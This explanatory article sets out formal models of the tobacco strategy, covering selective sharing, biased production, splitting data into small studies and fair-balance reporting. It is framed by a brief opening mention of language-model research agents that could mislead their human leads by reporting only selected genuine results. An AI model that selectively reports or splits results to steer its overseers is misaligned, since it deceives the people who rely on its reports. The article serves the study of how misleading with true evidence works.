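# The tobacco-strategy propagandist model applied to populations of AI research agents

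## The tobacco strategy and the standard model of a research community

The tobacco strategy is a way of misleading people about a scientific question by controlling which genuine results reach them. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway named it in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), after the cigarette companies' long campaign against the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Philosophers of science have since built mathematical models of the strategy to study whether one member of a research population can mislead the rest without reporting anything false. The models centre on a propagandist, an agent that shares only genuine results but selects them to favour a conclusion fixed in advance. The same question now arises in automated research pipelines, where many copies of a language model run experiments and report to one another and to human leads.

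### What the tobacco companies did

By the early 1950s the evidence against cigarettes was growing. In May 1950 the surgeon Evarts Graham and Ernst Wynder, a medical student when the work began, published a study of 684 lung cancer patients and wrote that the temptation to blame heavy cigarette smoking was strong. *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's testimony in the federal case against the cigarette makers, describes a wealth of replicated findings from clinics, population studies and laboratories by the middle of the decade. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts how the evidence also reached the public. *Reader's Digest* ran "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and the following year a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar grew tumours set off a media frenzy.

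On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the large tobacco companies met with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two weeks later they agreed to set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee. One company, Liggett, stayed out because it thought it best to ignore the controversy. The committee announced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, promising to fund independent research into smoking and health. These details come from the findings of fact that the US Department of Justice (2003) proposed in the same case. The Los Angeles Times (1994) put the committee's first-year budget at $1.2 million.

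A booklet followed in April, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which quoted 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and disease. The committee sent it to 176,800 doctors and a press list of 15,000. Weatherall and colleagues use the booklet as their example of *selective sharing*, one of two practices they take from Oreskes and Conway. Selective sharing means passing on other researchers' results only when they favour the chosen conclusion. The other practice, *biased production*, means running or funding experiments that use sound methods, and reporting only the favourable ones. The companies saw the need for something like it early. In December 1953 Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, listed "how to handle significantly negative research results" among the hurdles ahead.

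The real campaign was much more dishonest than these two definitions suggest. The Department of Justice accused the companies of deception, including publicly denying things they knew to be true, and noted that many contributors to the 1954 booklet had close ties to the industry. Brandt testified that no substantial study in the 1950s contradicted the link between smoking and lung cancer. If so, the committee had few contrary results to share, and it mostly promoted critics' doubts and research on other possible causes, such as viruses and air pollution. The models instead assume a stream of experiments, some of which give the wrong result by chance.

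The history cannot show how much the tobacco strategy mattered. Policy might have moved slowly even without propaganda, because smoking was an ingrained habit, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave a lot of money to politicians. In a simulation, researchers can run the same community with and without a propagandist and compare the results. Weatherall and colleagues claim only that their models give evidence that the mechanism has the potential to operate in the world, which supplements the historical record but does not replace it.

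### A community that learns by trial

The underlying model of a research community comes from economics. Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published it in 1998 as a general account of how people learn from their neighbours. The philosopher Kevin Zollman reinterpreted the agents as scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and most later work on the subject starts from his version.

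The agents in the model are like doctors choosing between two treatments. Action A is the old treatment, which everyone knows succeeds half the time. Action B is a new treatment whose chance of success is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.05. The agents know that one of these figures is right, but not which. In the simulations the true figure is always 0.5 + ε, so B is the better treatment, and the question is whether the community will find out. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine.

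Every agent has a *credence*, the probability it gives to the claim that B is better. The simulation draws the starting credences at random between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent performs B n times if its credence is above 0.5, or A n times if it is below 0.5. A single trial, with its success or failure, is a *run*, and the batch of n runs is a *study*. Neighbours share their studies, and each agent uses Bayes' rule to update its credence on its own study and those of its neighbours. The simulation ends when every agent favours A or every agent is nearly certain of B. Zollman set the threshold for near-certainty at 0.9999, and Weatherall and colleagues set it at 0.99.

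These agents are rational in a limited way. O'Connor and Weatherall, in *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, call them "myopic Bayesians" because they always take the action that currently looks best and never try B merely to learn about it. An agent in Zollman's model also takes reports at face value, updating on what a neighbour's experiment found but inferring nothing from the neighbour's choice to run it. This does little harm when everyone shares all their results, but it leaves agents open to a propagandist who shares only some.

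The two fixed hypotheses are a convenience, and some versions of the model drop them. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018), for instance, gives each agent a probability distribution over all possible success rates for each action. The simpler version lets one calculate by hand how any study changes an agent's credence.

### What one study is worth

Suppose a study of B produces s successes and f failures, with s + f = n. If B is better, the probability of that particular sequence is (0.5 + ε) multiplied by itself s times, times (0.5 − ε) multiplied by itself f times. If B is worse, the two numbers change places. Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply its odds, which are the credence c divided by 1 − c, by the ratio of the first probability to the second. Most of the factors cancel, and what remains is

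$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{s-f}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\ln\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}}=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+(s-f)\,\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}$$

The quantity on the left is the agent's *log-odds*, which is zero at a credence of 0.5, positive above that and negative below. With ε at 0.05, the hypothesized success rates are 0.55 and 0.45, so each success adds ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, and each failure subtracts the same amount. The agent is therefore tracking successes minus failures.

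A study of ten runs with four successes and six failures has a score of −2, which lowers an agent's log-odds by about 0.40. An agent that began with a credence of 0.5 ends at 0.40 and stops testing B. An agent that began at 0.7 drops from log-odds of 0.85 to 0.45, a credence of 0.61, and keeps testing B. The table lists the common outcomes of a ten-run study for an agent that starts at 0.5, with the probability of each when B's true success rate is 55%.

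| Successes in ten runs | Change in log-odds | Credence afterwards | Probability of this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.31 | 7.5% |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 16.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 23.4% |
| 6 | +0.40 | 0.60 | 23.8% |
| 7 | +0.80 | 0.69 | 16.6% |

The probability of four or fewer successes is about 26%, so more than a quarter of honest ten-run studies support the wrong conclusion by chance. Such a study is a *spurious result*. Another 23% are ties, which don't change anyone's beliefs, and only about half support the right conclusion.

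The evidence favors the truth in the long run because each run adds an average of 0.1 to the score (0.55 minus 0.45), but this drift is slow. An agent at even odds needs 23 more successes than failures to pass a credence of 0.99, which takes about 230 runs at that rate.

How the runs are grouped also makes no difference to an agent that sees all of them. A hundred runs give the same final score whether they come from one large study or ten small ones. Grouping matters only when the agent doesn't see some of the studies.

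### How an honest community gets it wrong

The same arithmetic shows why an agent that favours A learns nothing about B from its own work. A, the old treatment, succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse, so both hypotheses give any run of A the same probability, and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The agent can still change its mind if a neighbour is testing B. But once every agent's credence that B is better falls below 0.5, nobody tests B again, and the community stays in a *false consensus* permanently, even without a propagandist.

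In a small example from Zollman, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two above 0.5 try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both of their experiments come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each lowers everyone's log-odds by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. (The ten-run study with four successes has almost the same weight.) After the four share their results, their credences are 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so nobody will try the treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

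Sharing results stopped the research, because the most hopeful of the four saw a colleague's disappointing result as well as her own. Both results were genuine. If she had seen only her own, her credence would have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment, which would probably have come out right.

A community can also be unlucky before any data arrive. If starting credences are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, four agents will all start below 0.5 one time in sixteen, and then nobody ever tests B. For ten agents, the chance is about one in a thousand.

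The community can be permanently wrong only in favour of A, the familiar option, because once every agent settles on A, no new evidence about B arrives. If B is in fact the worse treatment, agents who wrongly favour it keep performing it and eventually learn from their own failures. Zollman notes that the community is then certain to reach the right answer. A propagandist who promotes the familiar option benefits from this asymmetry from the start.

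### Who hears from whom

The last part of the model is the network, which determines who each agent's neighbours are. This literature mostly uses two kinds. In a *cycle*, the agents form a ring and each exchanges results with the agent on either side. In a *complete network*, everyone exchanges results with everyone else. If six members of a ten-agent community each run a ten-run study of B, every agent in the complete network updates on all sixty runs, while each agent in the cycle sees at most thirty and some may see none.

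Zollman ran 10,000 simulations of each arrangement and found that, surprisingly, the cycle reached the truth more often than the complete network, though it took many more rounds. The *Zollman effect* is this finding that sparser communication can make a community slower but more often right. In a dense network, a string of bad results reaches everyone at once. In a sparse one, some agents miss it, keep testing B, and produce the evidence that later corrects the others.

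He then checked every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, the share of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. After a disappointing round for B, on average four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size.

The advantage of sparse networks is less general than the first papers suggested. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) repeated the simulations over a wider range of settings and found that the original results did not hold when the success rates of the two actions or the size of the community changed. Sparse networks have an advantage only when the problem is hard, which in this model means few agents, a small ε or small studies. On easy problems, agents tend to find the answer whatever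 the network looks like.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts the restriction. He also reports some support from several experiments with people, in which groups searching for the best of many possible solutions sometimes did better when their members could see less of one another's work. Those tasks were not bandit problems, so they support the general idea but do not test this particular model. The delay is a real drawback, and he thinks whether it is worth accepting depends on the problem the group faces.

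## Misleading readers by passing on selected results of others

Weatherall and colleagues added a propagandist to Zollman's community of scientists, along with policymakers for the propagandist to mislead. The policymakers follow the research but run no experiments, and the scientists never hear from them. A member of the public or the head of a laboratory could fill the same role, so *reader* is a better general name.

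### Who sees what

The scientists behave as before, and the propagandist does not interfere with them. Each reader listens directly to a fixed number of scientists, from one to all of them. The propagandist sees every scientist's study, but in each round sends all the readers only the new studies that favour A, meaning those in which B failed more often than it succeeded. The readers then update on everything they have received from the scientists and the propagandist, and like the scientists they take it all at face value.

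Readers start out sceptical that B is the better action. The simulation draws their initial credences uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so the average is 0.25. If the average ends below 0.25, the propagandist has influenced readers more than the scientists have.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and recorded what the readers believed when the scientists reached agreement. They counted only the runs in which the scientists agreed on the truth. The excluded runs, in which the scientists settled on A, made up at most a tenth of the total, and readers tended to go wrong in those too.

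Without a propagandist, the readers lag slightly behind the scientists and end up with accurate beliefs over a wide range of settings. With one, in many settings they end up nearly certain that A is better, while every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is. No one has done bad science or kept a result from being published, and the full record supports B. The readers are wrong only because they saw too large a share of the results that favor A.

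### A tug of war over belief

The readers receive two streams of evidence that pull in opposite directions. Weatherall and colleagues describe an average round with a simple approximation, in which the reader's credence c is multiplied by one factor for each stream:

$$c_{t+1}=Y_P\times Y_S\times c_t$$

Here Y_S is the effect of the studies that the reader hears directly from scientists, and Y_P is the effect of the studies that the propagandist passes on. Let k be the number of scientists the reader consults and r the fraction of scientists who are currently testing B. Then

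$$Y_S=\left(\frac{1}{c_t+(1-c_t)X}\right)^{rk},\qquad X=\left(\frac{0.5-\varepsilon}{0.5+\varepsilon}\right)^{2n\varepsilon}$$

The exponent 2nε is the number by which successes exceed failures in an average study of n runs. X is the probability of such a study if B is worse, divided by its probability if B is better. Because X is less than 1, the fraction in brackets is greater than 1. The reader applies this fraction once for each study of B heard directly.

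The propagandist's factor has the same form:

$$Y_P=\left(\frac{1}{c_t+(1-c_t)\tilde X}\right)^{rz},\qquad \tilde X=\left(\frac{0.5-\varepsilon}{0.5+\varepsilon}\right)^{2\tilde E-n}$$

In this formula, z is the number of spurious results the community would produce in a round if everyone tested B. It equals the number of scientists, K, times the probability that a study has more failures than successes. Ẽ is the average number of successes in such a study. Since Ẽ is always less than n/2, the exponent 2Ẽ − n is negative, which makes the second X greater than 1 and Y_P less than 1.

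Larger studies, a larger ε and more scientists consulted all raise Y_S. Y_P falls further below 1 as the community grows, because a bigger community produces more spurious results. Y_P moves back towards 1 as ε grows, because fewer studies then give spurious results. If more scientists take up B, both sides gain, since the propagandist can use only studies of B.

Study size affects Y_P in two ways. As studies grow, spurious results eventually become rarer, but each one is more convincing. Among small studies, spurious results first become more common with size. With a success rate of 0.55 and an even number of runs, the probability of a spurious result rises from 20% for two runs to 26% for ten, because ties become less common. It then falls to 25% at twenty runs and 13% at a hundred.

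### Where the balance tips

Both factors depend on the reader's current credence, which makes them awkward to compare. On the log-odds scale, a given study moves every reader by the same amount, whatever their credence. The average movement per round then determines which side wins in the long run, and it is easy to calculate if every scientist tests B.

Take studies of ten runs and a success rate of 0.55. An average study has one more success than failure, so it raises a reader's log-odds by 0.20. About 26% of studies are spurious, and these have on average three more failures than successes, so each lowers the log-odds by about 0.61. (Weatherall and colleagues also give a straight-line approximation for Ẽ, but they intend it for larger studies. At ten runs it gives 4.08 successes where the exact figure is 3.49, and the 0.61 comes from the exact figure.)

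A reader who hears k of the K scientists directly therefore moves, on average, by

$$0.20\,k-0.26\times0.61\,K$$

in each round. The two terms are equal when k is about 79% of K. A reader who hears a smaller share than that drifts towards the falsehood, even though the spurious studies are only a quarter of the total and the reader may be hearing from most of the field.

The drift can be fast. In a community of 20, a reader who consults 10 scientists gains 2.0 in log-odds per round from them and loses 3.2 to the propagandist. This reader falls from a starting credence of 0.25 to below 0.001 after five average rounds.

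Some of the propagandist's influence in this calculation comes from repetition. A reader may get a spurious study from the scientist who ran it, then again from the propagandist, and update on it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this feature of the model because repeating a finding does increase its influence on people. But a second copy of a study carries no new information, so a reader who used Bayes' rule correctly would ignore it. The version with double counting therefore cannot by itself support their claim that the strategy works on readers who update rationally.

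They therefore ran the simulations again without double counting. The results were qualitatively the same, though the propagandist was weaker, especially against readers who consulted many scientists. This matches the arithmetic, in which counting each study once means the propagandist can add only spurious results from the K − k scientists whom the reader doesn't hear directly. A reader who hears everyone is therefore immune. The break-even share drops from 79% to 44%, but a reader who follows a third of the field is still below it.

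The same calculation for other settings gives the following shares. Below them, the falsehood wins on average.

| Success rate of B | Runs per study | Spurious studies | Break-even share with double counting | Break-even share if each study counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 41% | 141% (out of reach) | 59% |
| 0.55 | 10 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
| 0.55 | 20 | 25% | 47% | 32% |
| 0.55 | 50 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
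| 0.55 | 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

With five-run studies and double counting, even a reader who listens to every scientist is misled. With hundred-run studies, a reader needs to hear from only about one scientist in twelve to break even. Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 50 hardly reduces the proportion of spurious studies, but it cuts the break-even share by more than half, because the weight of an average honest study grows in proportion to its size, while that of an average spurious study grows much more slowly.

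The calculation leaves out luck, which matters most when the two sides are close to balanced. It also assumes that everyone tests B. If only some do, both sides slow down by the same proportion, as long as the scientists the reader consults are typical of the rest.

### What helps and hurts the propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues tried communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 runs and success rates from 0.51 to 0.7, though not every combination.

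Consulting more scientists always helped readers resist the propagandist. With 20 scientists arranged in a cycle, doing studies of ten runs each at a success rate of 0.55, the propagandist convinced readers of the falsehood, but the effect weakened as readers consulted a larger share of the scientists.

A bigger difference between the two actions also protected readers. In the same community, with each reader hearing from half of the scientists, readers tended to reach the truth once B was clearly better. The change appears sharp in the table, where half of the scientists is too few when B's success rate is 0.55 but more than twice as many as needed when it is 0.60. Weatherall and colleagues think this is especially relevant to medicine, where bodies vary so much that studies of a real effect often disagree.

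The simulations of study size used a complete network of ten scientists and a success rate of 0.55, with each reader hearing from nine of the scientists. When studies were large enough, the propagandist had almost no effect because there were too few misleading results to pass on. By the log-odds calculation, readers who hear from nine scientists move away from the truth when studies have nine runs or fewer, and toward it when studies have ten or more.

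Larger studies help protect readers from a propagandist even when the total amount of data stays the same. Weatherall and colleagues tested this by giving the community 100 runs per round and dividing them among different numbers of scientists, for instance two scientists with 50 runs each or ten with 10 each. Without a propagandist, the readers did well however the runs were divided. With one, they did worse as the studies got smaller, because dividing the same data into smaller studies produces more misleading results, and the propagandist can share only those.

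Adding scientists can make readers worse off. The extra data favour the truth, but a busy reader can follow only a limited number of scientists. Suppose a reader consults ten scientists, each running ten-run studies at a success rate of 0.55. If those ten are the whole field, the reader's log-odds rise by about 0.4 per round, even with double counting. They fall by 1.2 in a field of 20 and by 5.9 in a field of 50. The reader's own sources supply the same evidence in all three cases, but a larger field gives the propagandist more spurious results to pass on.

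The simulations mostly bear this out. The exceptions arise because the size of a community also affects how long its scientists take to agree. If readers consult a fixed share of the scientists instead of a fixed number, the same side wins in a bigger field, but it wins faster.

### When slow agreement hurts the public

Zollman found that sparse networks, which take longer to reach consensus, can be better at finding the truth. A propagandist complicates the case for sparse networks, because he can pass selected results on to readers while the scientists still disagree.

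The reader in the earlier example, who consults 10 of the 20 scientists, loses about 1.2 in log-odds per round. In a complete network, a scientist who began with a credence of 0.55 passes 0.99 after two average rounds, and by then the reader's credence has fallen from 0.25 to 0.03. In a cycle, where each scientist sees only three studies per round, the same rise takes eight rounds, and by then the reader's credence has fallen to about 3 in 100,000.

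When the scientists influence the reader more than the propagandist does, the extra rounds help the reader instead. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, readers did better when the scientists formed a cycle if studies had twenty runs and the success rate was 0.7. With five-run studies and a success rate of 0.55, readers did better when the scientists formed a complete network and settled quickly. A network that keeps scientists from settling too early can therefore also give the propagandist more time to influence the public.

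The damage does depend on the propagandist being present. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, modelled 20 scientists and 20 citizens with no propagandist, and let the citizens see every result. They pointed out that Weatherall and colleagues had tried only two kinds of network, and they sampled many more at random. Denser networks made the scientists more likely to reach the truth and the citizens less likely to do so.

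In the extreme case, the scientists were isolated from one another. Fewer than half ended up favouring B, because anyone discouraged by an unlucky study stopped testing it and heard nothing that could change their mind. Nearly all the citizens correctly favoured B, because they read the results of every scientist who kept testing it.

A sparsely connected community served the public well in this model but badly in the one with a strong propagandist. These findings are consistent if readers' beliefs depend on both how long scientists keep producing evidence and which side the evidence that reaches them favors. Ferrari and colleagues also found that when agents distrusted results from scientists whose opinions differed from their own, few networks led even half of the citizens to the true belief, and moderately connected networks did best.

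### Does the propagandist need a steady supply of wrong results?

The model favors the propagandist by assuming that scientists keep testing B every round, so new spurious results keep arriving. Some real questions have only a limited number of worthwhile experiments, and once everyone knows the results, the propagandist has none left to share selectively.

Schöppl built a model with this limit in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*. Its world contains only nine pieces of evidence about a hypothesis. Any piece may point the wrong way, and every agent knows exactly how each one bears on the hypothesis. Thirty agents look for the evidence and share what they find, but a quarter of them share only the misleading pieces.

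Schöppl measured error as the distance between the agents' beliefs and the belief that all the evidence together would justify. Even with a finite stock of evidence, the selective agents roughly doubled the average error between steps 10 and 50, and it stayed higher for the full 100 steps. This average includes the fifth of the simulations in which no misleading evidence existed and the selective agents had nothing to share. Schöppl's selective agents belonged to the community, whereas the propagandist of Weatherall and colleagues is outside it, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

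A propagandist can also mislead people with accurate results. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola funded and promoted research on the health benefits of exercise. Nobody accused the scientists of poor work, and inactivity does contribute to obesity. But if someone already knows that obesity is common and then learns that inactivity explains a good deal of it, it can be rational for them to lower their estimate of the role of sugary drinks, because there is less obesity left for the drinks to explain.

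O'Connor and Freeborn use a standard model of cause and effect to show that passing on selected results can mislead even a learner who makes no mistakes. This also resembles much of what the tobacco committee did when it promoted research on other causes of lung disease. Larger studies don't prevent the problem, because the studies being passed on are already correct.

### The fair journalist

Selection can also do harm when nobody intends it. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. According to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry used this rule to insist on coverage for science that suited it.

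To study the rule, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who sees all the scientists' results and is the readers' only source. In each round the journalist shares one randomly chosen study that favours B and one that favours A. If no new study favours one of the options, the journalist repeats the study used for that option in the previous round. Until each option has had at least one study in its favour, the journalist shares only one study. They compared this journalist with one who shares two studies chosen at random from all the results and with one who shares everything.

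The simulations covered complete networks of 6, 10 and 20 scientists, studies of 5, 10 and 20 runs, and success rates of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. Averaged over simulation runs, the fair journalist never left readers with more accurate beliefs than the other two did, and for many settings left them with much less accurate ones. In cycle networks, fairness either did harm or made no difference. Readers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but much more slowly, as they would under a propagandist too weak to stop them.

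Fair reporting slows the reader's learning because it hides how much more often studies favour B than A. With ten-run studies and a success rate of 0.55, about 50% of studies favour B and 26% favour A. Most of the evidence for B lies in that ratio of nearly two to one, which the journalist replaces with one to one. The reader can then learn only from a small difference in strength. A study that favours B raises the log-odds by 0.71 on average, and one that favours A lowers them by 0.61, so a fair pair, with one study of each kind, adds about 0.10. Two random studies add 0.40 on average. A reader who starts with a credence of 0.25 needs about ten average rounds of fair reporting to reach even odds, compared with about three rounds of random pairs, or one round if the journalist shares the work of all ten scientists in a ten-member community.

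In the limiting case of one-run studies, fair reporting teaches nothing at all. Every success comes with a failure, and the two cancel exactly.

Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a journalist who reports only surprising results. This sometimes led readers to the wrong conclusion, but the outcome depended so heavily on study size that they judged it ambiguous. Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You’ll Read Today*, studied such habits with a different model. Its events vary along a continuous scale, like the severity of a hurricane season, and readers try to learn what is typical. Society regards one point on the scale as neutral. After reporting an event on one side of that point, the fair journalist reports the next event that falls on the other side.

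Fair reporting, with one event below the neutral point for every event above it, pulls readers' estimate towards neutral unless the neutral point is the true average. If the true average is one standard deviation above the neutral point, the average of the reported events is only 0.38 of a standard deviation above it. For example, if hurricane seasons have grown more severe, readers who hear about a mild season for every bad one will underestimate the change.

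Mohseni and colleagues find that fair reporting sometimes helps readers. Journalists who exaggerate or report only extreme events push readers' estimates too far from neutral. Fair reporting can pull those estimates back, and for this reason it reduced the average error across the settings in the study. The benefit disappeared when readers had confirmation bias, which here means they tended to reject reports far from what they already believed. Fair reporting gave these readers two separate clusters of events, and they could settle on whichever was closer to their existing beliefs.

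The effect of treating two opposing sides equally depends on what they get an equal share of. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies two advocates with opposite aims who each hold a large pool of genuine observations. The audience averages the observations it sees. In one example, a fifth of the observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows nines and the other shows the same number of fours, the audience estimates 6.5 instead of 5.

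Suppose instead that each advocate gets the same number of slots, each assigned to a particular observation before anyone knows its value, and that a slot stays empty if the advocate withholds its observation. The advocate who wants a high estimate then fills only a fifth of their slots, while the opponent fills four fifths. The audience sees four fours for every nine and estimates 5. Cao and Sun show that this result depends on leaving the unused slots empty. If the advocates may transfer all their unused space to the observations they like, the estimate returns to 6.5.

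## Misleading readers by running experiments and reporting only some

A propagandist who only passes on other people's results depends on some of those results being misleading. The cigarette companies also paid for research, so Weatherall and colleagues modeled this by giving the propagandist a budget for experiments.

In each round of this version, the propagandist performs B a set number of times, divides the runs into studies, and sends readers only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. The propagandist uses the same methods as the scientists, and B has the same success rate for both. Nobody invents data or designs a test to fail. Weatherall and colleagues point out that researchers often withhold results in this way and that not everyone considers it especially unethical.

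The readers are the same as before, but the propagandist's studies are new to all of them, so double counting isn't a complication here as it was with selective sharing.

### How large a budget the propagandist needs

The simulations covered communities of 4 to 20 scientists and success rates of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. The propagandist's capacity to run studies ranged from that of one scientist to that of the whole community. In one set, the success rate was 0.55, ten scientists and the propagandist all did studies of ten runs each, and each reader heard from half of the scientists. The more studies the propagandist could run, the less likely readers were to believe the truth.

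Once all the scientists are testing B, the five that a reader hears from add about 1.0 to the reader's log-odds per round. Each of the propagandist's studies subtracts 0.16 on average, counting the three in four that go unreported as zero. By this rough arithmetic, six studies a round fall just short of cancelling the scientists' influence, and seven are enough to move the reader towards the falsehood. Seven studies take 70 runs, compared with 100 for the whole community.

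The propagandist's task is easier early on, because some scientists still doubt B and perform A, while the propagandist tests B from the start. If only half the scientists are testing B, four studies a round are enough.

Readers who consult more scientists are harder to mislead, as they were under selective sharing. Each extra scientist adds 0.20 to a reader's log-odds per round, and the propagandist needs about 1.3 more ten-run studies to offset that. A bigger difference between the treatments helps readers even more. At a success rate of 0.7, an honest ten-run study adds 3.4 to a reader's log-odds and the propagandist's average study subtracts only 0.10, so the propagandist needs 34 studies to cancel one honest study.

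Under biased production, extra scientists no longer supply the propagandist with material, and Weatherall and colleagues report that a larger community is always good for readers. That claim may need qualifying, because a reader who follows five scientists gets five studies per round whether the field has 10 scientists or 50. The larger field helps this reader only if it changes how long the scientists take to agree.

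### Why small studies serve the propagandist best

So far the propagandist has run studies of the same size as everyone else's, which is a poor use of the budget. Suppose the budget covers 50 runs, each with a success rate of 0.55. On average, 22.5 of them fail. If the propagandist reports each failed run as a separate study and leaves out the successes, each failure lowers the reader's log-odds by about 0.20, for a total of about 4.5.

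If the same fifty runs are grouped into five studies of ten, there are on average only 1.3 unfavourable studies to report, and these lower the reader's log-odds by about 0.8. A single study of fifty runs has a one in five chance of being unfavourable, and the average drop in log-odds is about 0.2. The table gives these cases and some in between. The last column shows the credence of a reader who started at 0.25 and whose log-odds changed by the average amount.

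| How the propagandist divides 50 runs | Unfavourable studies, on average | Average change in log-odds | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 studies of 1 | 22.5 | −4.5 | 0.004 |
| 25 studies of 2 | 5.1 | −2.0 | 0.04 |
| 10 studies of 5 | 4.1 | −1.4 | 0.07 |
| 5 studies of 10 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.13 |
| 2 studies of 25 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 study of 50 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.21 |

A reader who saw all 50 runs would gain 1.0 on average and end at 0.48.

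In this model, splitting a study never hurts the propagandist. Suppose the propagandist splits a study in half. If failures outnumber successes in both halves, the propagandist reports both, which has the same effect as reporting the whole study. If successes outnumber failures in both, the propagandist reports neither, and would have withheld the whole study anyway. If the halves disagree, the propagandist withholds the half with more successes than failures, so its successes no longer offset failures in the other half. The same reasoning applies to splitting each half again, down to single runs.

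In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, a propagandist with 50 runs competed against ten scientists doing ten-run studies at a success rate of 0.55. Readers listened to all ten scientists. The smaller the propagandist's studies were, the worse the readers did, and a propagandist who ran a few large studies misled nobody. These results agree with the log-odds calculation, in which the ten scientists add 2.0 per round. The propagandist's single-run studies easily outweigh that, two-run studies roughly match it, and larger ones fall short.

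Weatherall and colleagues also give an extreme example, in which the propagandist has 1,000 runs. If B has a success rate of 0.55 and the propagandist treats each run as a separate study, the propagandist can report about 450 failures and no successes, as if B never worked. That would lower a reader's log-odds by 90. If all 1,000 runs were instead one study, the chance of more failures than successes would be less than one in a thousand, so the propagandist would almost certainly have nothing to report.

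No sensible person would believe 450 failures in a row. Even if B were the worse treatment, it would succeed 45% of the time, so the chance of 20 straight failures would be about six in a million. The readers in the model never notice because they trust every report and consider only two hypotheses. Weatherall and colleagues seem to have more skeptical readers in mind when they advise the propagandist to choose "the smallest n they can get away with". In many fields nobody would publish a single run as a study, but a ten-run study with four successes looks like any other small study.

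Ordinary significance tests create the same incentive. With the usual 5% threshold, a treatment that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in its favour. If a researcher runs five small studies instead of one large one and reports only a study with such a result, the chance of having one to report rises to almost 12%.

### Running studies or borrowing them

Weatherall and colleagues argue that selectively sharing other people's papers is often more effective for a propagandist than running experiments and reporting only some of them, particularly when the community is large and the problem is hard or the studies are small. Sharing is also cheap, whereas an industry study can cost a lot, produce unfavorable results, and meet with suspicion because of who paid for it.

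The claim holds if the propagandist's studies are the same size as the scientists'. A study the propagandist runs then has the same average effect as one from the community. The propagandist would have to run ten studies a round, as much work as the whole community does, to match what ten scientists already supply.

The comparison changes when the propagandist can choose the size of the studies. In the table, ten scientists all test B, which has a success rate of 0.55. The table shows how much selective sharing with double counting lowers a reader's log-odds per round, and how many of the propagandist's own single runs would lower them by the same amount.

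| Runs in each scientist's study | Runs by all ten scientists | Log-odds lost to selective sharing | Single runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.42 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.59 | 18 |
| 50 | 500 | 1.97 | 22 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.65 | 18 |

The number in the last column hardly changes, even though the community's work grows twentyfold. With ten-run studies, the propagandist can match selective sharing by doing less than a fifth as many runs as the community. With hundred-run studies, it needs about 2% as many. So the advantage of selective sharing depends heavily on whether readers would accept very small studies from the propagandist.

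Biased production also works in some situations where selective sharing has little or no effect. If readers count each study once, a reader who hears nine of the ten scientists loses just 0.16 per round to selective sharing, which two single runs would match. A reader who hears all ten is immune to selective sharing but can still be misled by studies the propagandist has run. And if few scientists are testing B, perhaps because the question is new or most of them have given up on it, the propagandist has few of their studies to share but can still run its own.

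Selective sharing has the advantage over running experiments in a large field where each reader follows only a few scientists, because the supply of spurious results grows with the field and the propagandist's budget does not. To match the misleading evidence from a community of 50 scientists running ten-run studies, the propagandist would need 88 single runs every round. The shared studies also come from independent scientists, whom readers have less reason to distrust. The model doesn't include this advantage, since its readers trust everyone equally, but it was probably a large part of the appeal for a tobacco company.

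A propagandist can also do both, as the cigarette companies did. The two effects then simply add up on the log-odds scale.

### Why not invent the data?

Weatherall and colleagues describe outright fraud as riskier than these strategies and often less effective. Their simulations include no fabricated studies and no penalty for getting caught, so this claim doesn't come from their model.

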